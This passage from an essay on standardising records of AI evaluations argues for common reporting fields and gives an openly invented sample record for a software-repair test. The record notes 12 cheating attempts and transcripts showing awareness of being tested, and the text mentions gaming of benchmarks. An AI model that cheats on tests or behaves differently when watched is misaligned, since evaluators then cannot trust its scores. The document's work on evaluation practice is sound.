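The main reason to start early is that missing information is hard to recover. If a tester didn't record the prompt or the token limit in 2024, and the company has since withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test. Batzner and colleagues say that large studies of evaluation results can need weeks of work on the data before any research begins. The weather centres' four-year revision also suggests that rules are slow to change once many organisations use them.

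The argument for waiting is that many of the measures are still bad. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems get more complex, and calls the situation "a mess".

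A standard could make this worse. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation, and NAAIMES notes that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score. If a government had passed a law in 2024 requiring a certain score on SWE-bench Verified, companies would still have to run the benchmark despite its known flaws.

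These objections are strong against standardising the tests, but much weaker against standardising what testers record. Reuel herself co-wrote Every Eval Ever. A common record also makes bad tests easier to spot, because a fault often shows up as an odd pattern across many models. So it seems sensible to standardise the record now and give any list of required tests an expiry date.

Some fields in the record still have to be mandatory, though. Every Eval Ever accepts partial records because it would otherwise lose most of the existing results, but this lets a record pass the format check with most of the useful fields empty. An exchange could adapt WMO's division into mandatory and recommended scores by requiring perhaps ten fields and recommending the rest.

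### A sample record for one evaluation

The following record is an illustration in which the model, the test, the tester and all the numbers are invented. The record roughly follows the five blocks of Every Eval Ever (source, model, configuration, results and individual items), with additions based on the advice of NAAIMES and ISED Canada.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 2026-0417, original; later corrections will be separate records |
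| Tester | A university laboratory, independent of the developer |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer gave free access and read the report before publication; it asked for no changes |
| Purpose | To compare how well models repair faults in business software |
| Model | Model X, version 2.1, reasoning effort "high" |
| Access | The developer's own public service, 3–9 September 2026 |
| Safeguards | On; the model refused four attempts, which count as failures |
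| Test | Repair Test 2.1.0, with 200 private tasks |
| Harness | Standard harness 1.4, with code and prompts public; no internet access |
| Limits | Three attempts per task; 2 million tokens per attempt, which 18 attempts reached |
| Grader | Automatic software tests; two engineers checked 40 results and disagreed with two |
| Score | 372 of 600 attempts succeeded, or 62.0% |
| 95% interval | 56.3% to 67.7%, with the three attempts at each task grouped together |
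| Successes per task | None: 50 tasks; one: 20; two: 38; three: 92 |
| Cheating | 12 attempts, which count as failures |
| Technical failures | Nine lost connections; the tester repeated all nine attempts |
| Reference model | 31.5%; expected range 28% to 35% |
| Leakage check | 64.0% on 50 similar public tasks |
| Awareness of the test | Mentioned in 21 of 600 transcripts |
| Changes since version 2.0.0 | Three tasks with wrong file names removed; the score of Model X 2.0 rises from 55.5% to 56.3% |
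| Cost | $4,800, or $8 per attempt |
| Public item results | Task numbers, with a pass or failure for each attempt |
| Withheld | Task texts and transcripts; government institutes can request them |

A reader can use this to recalculate the results in several ways. The model solved 150 tasks at least once, so a company could advertise 75 per cent. It solved only 92 tasks every time, or 46 per cent, which is the better figure for somebody who can't check the repairs. If the cheats counted as successes, the main score would be 64.0 per cent instead of 62.0. The margin of error is nearly 6 points when the attempts are correctly grouped by task, but would be about 4 if the 600 attempts were treated as independent.

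Removing the three faulty tasks accounts for 0.8 points of the apparent rise from 55.5 to 62.0 per cent between the two versions of the model. To find out whether the other 5.7 points could be luck, a reader would compare the two versions' public results for each task. The leakage check is less informative because, with only 50 public tasks, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. The public tasks may therefore have leaked without the record showing it.
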